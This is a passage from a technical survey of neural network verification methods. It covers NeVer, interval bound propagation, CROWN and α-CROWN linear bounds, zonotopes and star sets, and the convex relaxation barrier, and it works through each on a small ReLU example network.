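Their tool, NeVer, replaces the sigmoid with a staircase of boxes that encloses the curve. Each box is p wide. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a height of p/4 is enough to contain the curve over that width. A solver called HySAT then searches for inputs that would violate the property if each neuron could take any value inside its box. If there are none, the property holds for the real network. Otherwise, NeVer runs the real network on an input the solver found. If the output violates the property, that input is a counterexample. If not, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and tries again.

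The network failed the test at ±0.35 metres. NeVer found counterexamples up to ±0.55 and proved the property at ±0.575, so the bound it proved was within 0.025 metres of the tightest valid one. Ordinary testing had given little sign of the problem. When Pulina and Tacchella left out each training example in turn and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123. But using the solver, they found joint angles for which the network predicted 0.484 metres and a simulator of the arm gave 0.17.

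Greater precision took much more computing time. On a network with three hidden neurons and the easy limit of ±0.65, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and almost 27 hours with p = 0.005. NeVer therefore starts with wide steps and narrows them only when necessary.

Pulina and Tacchella also used failed proofs to improve the network. They took an input for which the staircase version broke the limits and the real network didn't, added it to the training data with the simulator's answer, and retrained. After one addition they could prove ±0.4 metres, and after a second, ±0.355. In the first round, ten networks retrained with a random extra example instead reached only ±0.47 to ±0.6. An automatic version for cases where no simulator exists, which labels the new examples with the network's own answers, reached ±0.45. In some cases, however, adding a single example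 left NeVer unable to confirm limits it had proved before.

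## Interval arithmetic and why its bounds grow too wide

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method in use today, goes through the network once, from input to output, and calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from the limits on the previous layer. This takes about as long as running the network twice, and Gowal and colleagues used it on networks with 230,000 hidden neurons. By contrast, Pulina and Tacchella's most precise check of a network with three hidden neurons took almost 27 hours. The limits from interval bound propagation are always valid, but often far too wide to prove anything.

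### The rules for one layer

Take an affine layer z = Wa + b, and suppose that each incoming activation lies between known limits, l ≤ a ≤ u. A pre-activation is largest when every activation with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every activation with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. The limits on z are then

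lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

For example, let z = 3a₁ − 2a₂ + 1, with a₁ between 0 and 1 and a₂ between 1 and 2. The lower limit is 0 − 4 + 1 = −3 and the upper limit is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

An equivalent form describes each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2:

new centre = Wμ + b,

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. In the example the centres are 0.5 and 1.5 and both radii are 0.5, so z has centre −0.5 and radius 2.5, which again gives the interval from −3 to 2. Gowal and colleagues use this form because it needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. Convolutional layers are affine too, so the same rule covers them.

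If an activation function σ never decreases, as with ReLU and the sigmoid, then a pre-activation between l and u gives an activation between σ(l) and σ(u).

Soundness follows by induction over the layers. The claim is that for every input in the box, the activations of every layer lie within the calculated limits. For the input layer this is true by definition. Suppose it is true for one layer, and take any weight w on a connection from an activation a in that layer. If w is positive, wa lies between wl and wu, and if w is negative, it lies between wu and wl. Adding these inequalities over all incoming connections, and then the bias, gives exactly the two limits above, so every pre-activation in the next layer lies within its limits. Because σ never decreases, every activation does too. (This assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, and a later section deals with the consequences.)

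The cost is about two forward passes, one for the centres and one for the radii.

Interval methods were invented for other purposes before they were applied to neural networks. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) cites Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis* for the arithmetic. For the general idea of running a program on a simple set that encloses all its possible values, it cites Patrick and Radhia Cousot's 1977 paper on abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing software. Albarghouthi dates the first use of interval arithmetic in neural network verification to 2018, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used intervals to prove rules about a network in 2003, so the date is too late if such proofs count as verification.

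### The small network and the dependency problem

In the example network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts h1 and h2 between 0 and 2, and therefore y between 0 and 4. The property y < 2.5 is true, but an upper bound of 4 doesn't prove it.

The intervals for h1 and h2 are the tightest possible, since each neuron reaches both 0 and 2. Combining them makes the bound on the sum too wide. The neuron h1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h2 only at (1, −1), so the two never equal 2 together. But the box for the pair (h1, h2) contains every combination of values from the two intervals, including (2, 2), where the sum is 4. The pairs that the network can produce fill only half of the box, the triangle where h1 and h2 are at least 0 and h1 + h2 is at most 2.

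When a quantity appears more than once in a calculation, interval arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate quantity, which can make the bounds too wide. This is called the dependency problem. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) illustrate it with x − x in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. The answer is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns the interval from −1 to 1, because it subtracts the largest x from the smallest to get the lower bound and the smallest from the largest to get the upper bound.

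In the example network, the repeated quantity is x2, which reaches the output with a weight of 1 through h1 and −1 through h2. When both neurons are on, the two contributions cancel and y = 2·x1. The radius rule removes the minus sign before adding, so x2 widens the interval twice when it should not widen it at all.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition under which interval bounds are exact for two affine layers with no activation function between them. The bounds are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input-output pair, the product of the weights along every path between the two has the same sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition but limit what a network can learn. Some other weights satisfy it too, but not many. If the network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the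 signs of only 19 of the 100 input-output pairs can be chosen freely, and those determine the rest.

Dependencies between inputs can also be lost before the first layer, when the user describes the input region as a box. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verified a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase rotates every symbol by the same angle, but a box lets each symbol rotate separately. They added the rotation to the network as an extra layer, so that a single pair of inputs controls all the symbols. This lowered the median bound on the reconstruction error by up to 41%. For phase errors of up to 10 degrees, they could certify 192 cases with the extra layer but only 19 with the box, even though they bounded the network itself with a tighter method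 than interval arithmetic.

### Compared with Thrun's linear programs

Thrun's forward phase solves a linear program for each limit on each neuron. If the only constraints are the limits on the earlier layer, the affine rule above gives the solution without the simplex algorithm. Thrun's first forward calculation is therefore the same as interval bound propagation, and it also gave an upper bound of 4 in the example.

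Interval bound propagation omits the steps that came after that calculation, in which the assumption y ≥ 2.5 tightened the limits on the hidden neurons until it led to a contradiction. It doesn't use the property until it has finished computing the bounds, and running it again would give the same numbers.

Interval bound propagation is faster than Thrun's method. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, Thrun's method needs 1,988 linear programs per pass. Interval bound propagation needs about 159,000 multiplications in total, which a laptop can do in well under a millisecond. Its bounds are also explicit formulas in the weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten them. Training with interval bounds, covered in a later section, relies on this.

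### How the excess grows with depth

Interval arithmetic passes each layer's box, including any impossible combinations of values, to the next layer, which adds more. Repeating the first layer of the example network without its ReLUs shows how quickly the error can build up. The layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), so applying it twice gives (2·x1, 2·x2), and inputs of radius 1 become outputs of radius 2. Interval arithmetic doubles the radius at each layer, so it gives a radius of 4. Every further pair of layers doubles the true radius and quadruples the calculated one. After twenty layers, the true radius is 1,024 and the calculated one is 1,048,576.

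For a chain of affine layers whose inputs have radius r, Mao and colleagues give the exact output radius as |W_L···W₂W₁|r and the interval arithmetic radius as |W_L|···|W₂||W₁|r. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the interval arithmetic radius the tightness, so a tightness of 1 means that the intervals are exact.

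Interval bounds are much too wide in an untrained network, where the weights are random. With d hidden neurons between an input and an output, the exact calculation adds d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √d. The interval calculation adds d positive terms, so its sum grows like d. For two layers with 500 neurons between them, the tightness is about 0.056, which means the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. By Mao and colleagues' formula, the intervals for a chain of ten such layers are on average more than 1.8 million times too wide.

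Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measured how much wider the intervals become from one layer to the next. In ReLU networks with Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose the starting weights, the expected width is multiplied by √n/4 at a layer with n incoming connections per neuron. One layer in their experiments had 32,768 connections per neuron, which gives a factor of 45. Some of this growth may reflect growth in the true range of the outputs. Starting with smaller weights makes the intervals narrower, but it shrinks the true range by the same factor, so the bounds are no tighter.

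Ordinary training does little to tighten interval bounds. Mao and colleagues measured a four-layer image classifier that had been trained to resist attacks, using input boxes so small that no neuron switched on or off within them. Its tightness was 0.001, while the same design trained with interval bounds reached 0.803. Le and colleagues note that interval bounds often become too wide to be useful on deep networks that were not trained for them.

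Linear bounds, explained in the next section, avoid much of this loss by expressing each neuron's limits in terms of the inputs. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) points out that they add no error on a chain of affine layers. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves that interval arithmetic is a special case of linear bounds, and that well-chosen linear bounds are always tighter.

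### A network that intervals can verify always exists

The width of the intervals depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute the same function, which maps inputs between 0 and 1 to outputs between 0 and 1. For these inputs, interval arithmetic returns [0, 1.5] for one network and [0, 1] for the other.

The small example network can be improved in the same way. We add one neuron and make the output y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), which equals y when y is at most 2 and equals 2 otherwise. Since y never exceeds 2 on the square, y′ and y are equal there. The interval for y is still [0, 4], so the interval for 2 − y is [−2, 2], and the intervals for the new neuron and y′ are both [0, 2]. The interval for y′ is exact, but it proves a bound on y only if we already know that y′ and y are equal on the square.

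Baader and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region while keeping interval bounds tight. For any such function f and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives accurate bounds on every box in the region. If f ranges from l to u on a box, the computed output interval lies inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ]. Because a box can be a single point, the network also approximates f to within δ.

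Their construction uses the same kind of cut-off many times. They divide the range of f into thin horizontal slices and build a separate network for each slice, with its output cut off at the slice's height. Interval arithmetic gives exactly the slice's height as the network's output if f is well above the slice throughout a box, and exactly zero if f is well below it. Errors can arise only in the few slices near the smallest and largest values of f in the box, and they are small because the slices are thin.

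The theorem sets no limit on the size of the network. Each slice is a sum of small bumps, and the construction may need a bump for every box that can be drawn on a grid. With 784 inputs and only two grid points per input, there are 3^784 boxes, or more than 10^374. Baader and colleagues left open how large the network has to be and how hard it is to find by training.

### Three points that no network can fully prove

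Two years later, Mirman and the same two colleagues published a result that seems to contradict the first. They considered three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. A network classifies each point by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network could be robust around each point at every radius below 1. They proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows interval arithmetic to verify this robustness for all three points at every radius below 1.

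The proof starts with a network that is robust at every radius below 1. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, some smaller interval strictly between them has interval arithmetic bounds that include that output. Some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has bounds that include 0. A radius below 1 covers that interval, and at that radius interval arithmetic fails to prove that the middle point is robust.

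A network with two hidden neurons shows the effect:

f(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

The network's output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that range, so the network is robust around all three points at every radius below 1. At radius 0.9, both neurons output 0 throughout the middle interval, and interval arithmetic correctly finds that f is 1. At radius 0.97, each neuron can reach 0.07, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4. The true minimum is 0.3, because x can't be 0.97 and −0.97 at once. Interval arithmetic can therefore prove robustness around the middle point only at radii below 0.95. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 10 with 100 raises that limit to 0.995.

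The two theorems are compatible because they make the choices in a different order. Baader and colleagues choose the network to suit a given tolerance, so for any radius below 1, however close to 1, some network can be verified at all three points with interval arithmetic. Mirman and colleagues fix the network first and then let the radius approach 1. The network's output at the edge of the interval shrinks towards 0 and eventually becomes smaller than the error in the bounds, however small that error is.

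The result also depends on the activation function. If the absolute value replaced ReLU, the network 1 − |x| would be enough, since interval arithmetic bounds |x| exactly and proves all three points at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems don't carry over to such functions, but in their preliminary experiments, networks that used them were no easier to train or verify.

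Their second theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, and networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at those points. For a radius α of at most 1, interval arithmetic cannot prove such a network robust on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At radius 0.5, this means nine or more points. Some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on these points, so the limit comes from interval arithmetic. The theorem does not contradict Baader and colleagues' result, because their networks can have more layers.

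Mirman and colleagues offer these limits as an explanation for the large gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on image benchmarks. The three-point theorem alone can't explain this gap. Benchmarks use a fixed radius, and as long as the boxes around images of different classes don't touch, Baader and colleagues' theorem guarantees that there is a network that intervals can verify on all of them. Finding such a network of practical size is harder. Mirman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

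## Linear bounds traced back to the input

Interval arithmetic proves only y ≤ 4 for the small example network because it keeps just a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, which loses the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. Linear bounds keep this dependence by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions (which may include a constant term, as in 2x + 1). When we add these functions, opposite terms cancel before we take a maximum. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) described CROWN, the version that leading verifiers now build on.

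### Two lines around a ReLU

The affine part of a layer is already linear, so only the activation function needs a relaxation, which is a pair of simpler functions that enclose it. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output always equals z, and if u is at most 0, the output is always 0, so neither case needs a relaxation.

An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a bend inside its range. Because ReLU is convex, its graph between l and u never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). This gives the upper line

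ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No other straight line gives a tighter upper bound, because any valid upper line must be at or above both end points and therefore at or above this line everywhere between them.

The lower line can be az for any slope a from 0 to 1, because az is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. In the example network, both neurons have limits −2 and 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1.

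Zhang and colleagues choose the slope a that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area, (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2, is linear in a, so its minimum is always at a = 0 or a = 1. They therefore use slope 1 if u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise. In the example, u equals |l|, so the rule gives slope 1, although every slope leaves the same area.

CROWN also covers the sigmoids that Thrun used. For positive z, the sigmoid bends downward, so the line joining the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For negative z, the joining line lies above the curve and the tangents lie below. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it to the right of zero, while the lower line starts at the right end and is tangent to the left of zero. If a tangent point would fall outside the range, CROWN uses the line joining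 the end points instead. It finds the tangent points by binary search. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, activation functions of this kind added about 20% to the computing time.

### Back-substitution

We find an upper bound on an output y by writing y exactly as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant, then eliminating one layer at a time.

1. Replace each activation by one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line, because a larger activation makes the sum larger. If its coefficient is negative, use the lower line.
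2. The expression is now linear in the pre-activations of that layer. Replace each pre-activation by its exact formula in terms of the layer before, and collect the terms.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a bound y ≤ A·x + d that holds for every input x in the region. Over a box, we can easily find the largest value of A·x + d by setting each input to whichever of its limits makes its term larger. For a box with centre μ and radius r, this maximum is A·μ + |A|·r + d. For a lower bound, we swap the upper and lower lines in the first step and subtract |A|·r in the last.

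The result is sound because each replacement in the first step can only raise the expression's value, and the second step leaves that value unchanged. But the lines enclose the ReLU only between l and u. Outside that range the upper line falls below the ReLU, so one wrong limit on a hidden neuron can invalidate the final bound.

Cancellation happens in the second step, back-substitution. A chain of affine layers has no activation functions to bound with lines, so back-substitution just multiplies the matrices together and its bounds are exact.

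In the example network, the upper lines are

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1,

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.

Adding them removes x2:

y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This is tighter than the interval bound of 4, but the property needs a bound below 2.5, so the method still has to return "unknown". The remaining error comes from the upper lines, which can lie above the true values. At the input (1, 1), for instance, h2 is 0 but its upper line is at 1. Choosing other lines would not help, because at the input (1, 0) both pre-activations equal 1 and every valid upper line is at least 1.5, so the upper bound on their sum can't be less than 3.

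Thrun's method did prove this property, in two rounds, because it used the assumption y ≥ 2.5 to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons. Linear bounds do better on the network with the extra neuron h3 = ReLU(−2·x1), where the true maximum of the sum is 2 and Thrun's method gives a bound of 4 at best. The upper line for h3 is −x1 + 1, and when it is added to x1 + 2, x1 also cancels, leaving a bound of 3. So neither method is always stronger. Linear bounds preserve the relationships between neurons from layer to layer, while Thrun's method uses the property being proved.

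### Bounding the hidden neurons first

A neuron's lines depend on its limits l and u, so we have to compute these intermediate bounds first. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives them exactly. For each later layer, CROWN treats every neuron as if it were an output and traces it back to the input, using the lines already drawn for the earlier layers.

Back-substitution gives tighter limits for the network with the cut-off from the previous section, y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), which has a second hidden layer. Interval arithmetic puts the new pre-activation, 2 − y, between −2 and 2. Back-substitution with flat lower lines (slope 0) in the first layer puts y between 0 and 3, and therefore 2 − y between −1 and 2. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, 0 and z, form a triangle around the ReLU with area −ul/2, and the tighter limits reduce this area from 2 to 1. Tighter limits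 can also show that a neuron is always on or always off, in which case it needs no relaxation.

Most of the computing time goes into these intermediate bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says that one backward pass takes about as long as the pass that computes a gradient in training. But a deep network needs such a pass for every hidden neuron beyond the first layer. For m layers of n neurons each, the total computation is proportional to m²n³, according to Zhang and colleagues. Running the network once takes about mn² multiplications, so the full procedure can take around mn times as much computation.

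This hardly matters for small networks. The digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has only one hidden layer, so it needs no extra passes. CROWN takes just under 2 million multiplications on it, compared with 159,000 for intervals. Zhang and colleagues handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Convolutional networks are harder because CROWN has to store a matrix linking one whole layer to another. Lyu and colleagues found that one small colour image and a four-layer convolutional network took more than 12 gigabytes of memory.

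Some methods give looser bounds than full back-substitution but take less computation. CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic for the hidden neurons and back-substitution only for the last layer. Lyu and colleagues developed a method that carries linear functions of the input forward, so that each layer needs only the functions of the layer before it. Computation therefore grows in proportion to depth rather than to its square. But at each layer, the forward method selects an upper or lower function for each neuron without accounting for how later layers will combine them, so it misses some cancellations. On a digit classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for intervals, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP, 0.027 for forward linear bounds and 0.25 for CROWN.

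### When a linear bound is worse than an interval

The lower bound on y in the example depends on the slopes. If h1 has lower slope a₁ and h2 has lower slope a₂, then

y ≥ a₁(x1 + x2) + a₂(x1 − x2) = (a₁ + a₂)x1 + (a₁ − a₂)x2.

The smallest value of this over the square is −(a₁ + a₂) − |a₁ − a₂|, which is −2 times the larger slope. The bound is −2 when both slopes are 1, as Zhang and colleagues' rule recommends, and 0, the true minimum, when both are 0. Interval arithmetic also gives 0, so the default version of CROWN gives a worse lower bound here than the much simpler method.

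Upper bounds can suffer too, because a negative coefficient brings in the lower line. In y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), the new neuron has coefficient −1. If its lower slope is a, then

y′ ≤ 2 − a(2 − y) ≤ 2 − a(2 − (x1 + 2)) = 2 + a·x1 ≤ 2 + a.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact bound of 2 on y′. Linear bounds with a = 0 also give 2, but the area rule sets a = 1 here, which loosens the bound to 3.

Lyu and colleagues explain how this happens. For an unstable neuron, interval arithmetic is equivalent to using two horizontal lines, at 0 and u. The sloping upper line never rises above u, so it is always at least as good. But a lower line with a positive slope falls below 0 when z is negative, so only a slope of 0 guarantees a result no worse than the interval bound.

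The difference can be large. Lyu and colleagues took an image classifier trained with interval bounds and computed lower bounds on the margins between the correct class and its rivals. The interval bounds averaged 2.13. Forward linear bounds with the area rule averaged about −246,000 and certified none of the 100 test images, while intervals certified roughly 30%. With slope 0 throughout, the linear bounds were slightly better than the intervals. On an ordinarily trained digit classifier, however, the area rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0.

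Even there, the area rule gives weak guarantees. Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest radius within which they could prove that the network would not reclassify an image as one randomly chosen wrong class, using a binary search because the lines depend on the radius. For a seven-layer classifier of small colour images, Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, reached an average radius of 0.00134. The area rule raised this by 26%, to 0.00169. On the usual scale, where pixel values span a range of 1, that is less than half of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

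### Choosing the slopes by gradient descent

A rule that uses only a neuron's limits cannot always find the best slope. For example, a network might have a single input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1), where the second is always on and so equals x + 1. For a lower bound on their sum, the best slope for ReLU(x) is 0, which gives the exact minimum of 0, while slope 1 gives −1. For a lower bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), the best slope is 1, which gives the exact minimum of −1, while slope 0 gives −2. The limits on ReLU(x) are the same in both cases, and only the sign of the other neuron's weight differs.

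Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treated the slopes as adjustable parameters, one for each unstable neuron, and tuned them to tighten the final bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, note that the technique also goes by the name α-CROWN, α being the usual symbol for the slopes. If L(x, α) and U(x, α) are the linear functions below and above the output, the two problems to solve are

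lower bound: maximise over α the minimum over x of L(x, α),

upper bound: minimise over α the maximum over x of U(x, α).

(Xu and colleagues print a minimum over α in the first line and a maximum in the second, which would pick the loosest bounds. The formulas above follow LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.)

The inner problem, finding the extreme of a linear function over a box, is easy. For the outer problem, Xu and colleagues use projected gradient steps. They compute how the bound changes with each slope, move every slope a little in the direction that improves the bound, and return any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of that range. In the example, suppose both slopes start at 1, where the lower bound on y is −2. The bound is −2 times the larger slope, so it improves only if both slopes fall. If one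 step lowers each slope to 0.5, the bound rises to −1, and a second step of the same size brings both slopes and the bound to 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because both neurons have positive coefficients, so their lower lines never enter the calculation.

Gradient steps can get stuck before reaching the best slopes. Thrun rejected nonlinear optimisation for a similar reason, since an optimiser that stopped too early could have made his method accept false rules. Here, stopping early can leave the bounds looser than necessary, but they remain sound because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

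The slopes affect the bounds on hidden neurons as well as the output bound. By adjusting all the slopes together, the optimiser can tighten the hidden bounds, which tightens the lines around those neurons and so the output bound. A linear program for the whole network has to take the hidden bounds as fixed. In an example plotted by Xu and colleagues, the linear program was much tighter than CROWN with default slopes, but gradient steps on the slopes soon gave a tighter bound than the linear program. A new linear program that used the improved hidden bounds was slightly tighter still. Xu and colleagues report that the gradient method can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

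*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 85 digit-classifier problems from the field's competition. It measured the average width of the bounds on a hidden neuron's pre-activation and counted how many of the roughly 756 neurons per problem remained unstable.

| Method | Average width | Unstable neurons |
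|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,028 | 634 |
| CROWN | 96 | 302 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 269 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 13 | 102 |

Mixed-integer programming considers each neuron's on and off cases separately and takes far more computation. Zhao and colleagues ran it on 512 processor threads with a 30-second time limit for each bound on each neuron. Their results show that at least three quarters of the average width of α-CROWN's bounds is error. Some of that error would remain even with the best possible slopes, as the next section explains.

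### Zonotopes, star sets and other shapes

Several other methods track linear relationships between neurons. They differ in the shape of the set they propagate through the network and in whether they work forward from the input or backward from the output.

ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, uses symbolic intervals, which bound each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs. At an unstable neuron, it generally replaces these functions with constants, 0 and the neuron's upper bound, so on the example network its bounds are no tighter than those from interval arithmetic. To compensate, ReluVal splits the input box into smaller boxes, in which fewer neurons are unstable.

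A zonotope is the shape we get by starting from a centre point and adding a number of line segments, each of which can contribute any part of its length. A parallelogram is a simple example. The verifiers AI2 and DeepZ carry zonotopes forward. Each neuron is one linear function of the inputs and of some error terms, which lie between −1 and 1 and which all the neurons share. AI2 handles an unstable ReLU by computing the on and off cases separately and enclosing both in a new zonotope. DeepZ draws two parallel lines around the ReLU, with slope u/(u − l), and adds one error term for the gap between them. In the example this gives

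h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₁,

h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₂,

and so y = x1 + 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which lies between −1 and 3. One forward pass is enough, but the parallel lines fix the lower slope at 0.5, and there is nothing to tune.

For each neuron, DeepPoly stores numerical limits and a lower and an upper linear function of the previous layer, then works backward by substitution. DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation and CROWN from work on adversarial examples, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they use the same relaxation and give the same bounds. According to Le and colleagues, DeepPoly also chooses a slope of 0 or 1, whichever gives the smallest area.

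A star set, used by the verification tool NNV, also describes each neuron as a linear function of shared variables, but these variables must satisfy a list of linear constraints. NNV passes star sets forward through the network. The approximate version adds one new variable for each unstable neuron, with three constraints: it is at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. It can therefore use both extreme lower lines at once, whereas CROWN uses only one, but finding a neuron's limits now requires solving a linear program. The exact version splits the set in two at each unstable neuron. This gives the true range of y, but the number of sets can double with every split.

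| Method | What it carries | Direction | Range for y in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Two numbers per neuron | Forward | 0 to 4 |
| ReluVal, before any cutting | Two linear functions of the inputs | Forward | 0 to 4 |
| DeepZ | A zonotope | Forward | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN or DeepPoly, slope 1 | Two linear functions of the previous layer | Backward | −2 to 3 |
| α-CROWN | The same, with tuned slopes | Backward, repeatedly | 0 to 3 |
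| Approximate star set | Linear functions with constraints | Forward | 0 to 3 |
| True range | | | 0 to 2 |

### From chains of layers to any graph

Zhang and colleagues described CROWN for a plain sequence of layers, but many networks have branches. In a residual network, for instance, a layer's input is also added to its output. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) extended the method to general computational graphs, in which each node is one elementary operation and the edges show which results it uses. The accompanying software library, auto_LiRPA, builds the bounds automatically from the graph.

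In back-substitution on a graph, several later operations may use the same value. Each contributes to that value's coefficient, and the program has to add up all the contributions before it goes further back. Otherwise it might apply the wrong line, since the choice between upper and lower depends on the sign of the total. The library therefore counts the later operations that have not yet contributed to each node and processes the node only when the count reaches zero. The method works for any operation that can be bounded above and below by linear functions. Xu, Shi and Zhang's examples included a Transformer, the design behind language models, whose operations a later section covers.

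The graph can also contain more than a neural network. Li and colleagues describe combining a controller, the equations of the machine it steers, and a measure of stability in one graph, then bounding the whole expression with α,β-CROWN, which relies on auto_LiRPA.

NeuralSAT also uses the library, and it and α,β-CROWN took the top two places in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The library is written in Python, so it is awkward to connect to verifiers written in other languages. LeCates and Wu's Luna, from 2026, is the first implementation of α-CROWN in C++. It starts with a quick interval pass, then runs backward passes only for hidden layers that still have unstable neurons. It keeps separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds, and for each backward pass that bounds a hidden layer. The optimiser tightens only the output bound, so the bounds on hidden neurons could loosen during optimisation.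 Luna prevents this by always using the tightest bounds found so far.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition, giving both tools 20 optimisation steps. On ordinary processors, Luna's bounds were tighter on average for five sets, equal for four and very slightly looser for two. The largest improvement was about 10%, on networks that approximate controllers. Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 problems within five minutes each, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. With a graphics processor, both finished every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast.

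Le and colleagues extended slope optimisation in 2026 to PReLU, an activation function that multiplies negative values by a learned slope p instead of setting them to zero. If p is between 0 and 1, the lower line can have any slope from p to 1. When p = 0, PReLU is the ordinary ReLU.

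## How tight bounds can be when each neuron is relaxed alone

Linear bounds give an upper bound of 3 on the small example network's output, whichever lines we draw. CROWN keeps only one lower line for each neuron, but a fuller description of each neuron would not tighten this bound, because no convex description that covers one neuron at a time gives an upper bound below 3.

### The triangle relaxation

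Suppose a ReLU neuron has pre-activation z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and output h. The smallest convex set containing the neuron's graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The three constraints from approximate star sets describe it exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation.

These inequalities for every unstable neuron, the exact equations of the affine layers, and the limits on the inputs together form a linear program for the whole network. Every real run of the network satisfies all the constraints, so the program's maximum is a sound upper bound on the output.

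In the example, that maximum is 3. The obstacle is the same as for linear bounds: at the input (1, 0), the triangles still allow h1 = h2 = 1.5. Tighter intermediate bounds can't help, since the limits of −2 and 2 are already exact. Any other convex relaxation of a single neuron has to contain the triangle, so no tuning of such relaxations proves y < 2.5 from the input region alone. (Thrun's method proved it by also using the assumption about the output.)

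### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to every method that encloses each activation function separately between a convex lower function and a concave upper function, such as interval arithmetic, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. For a ReLU network with given intermediate bounds, none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangles.

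The family also includes methods that keep the real activation function and relax the equations between layers. Such a method lets each pre-activation vary independently of the inputs, but charges a price λ for each unit of difference between z and its correct value. In the example, this gives

y ≤ max [ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − λ(z1 − x1 − x2) − λ(z2 − x1 + x2)],

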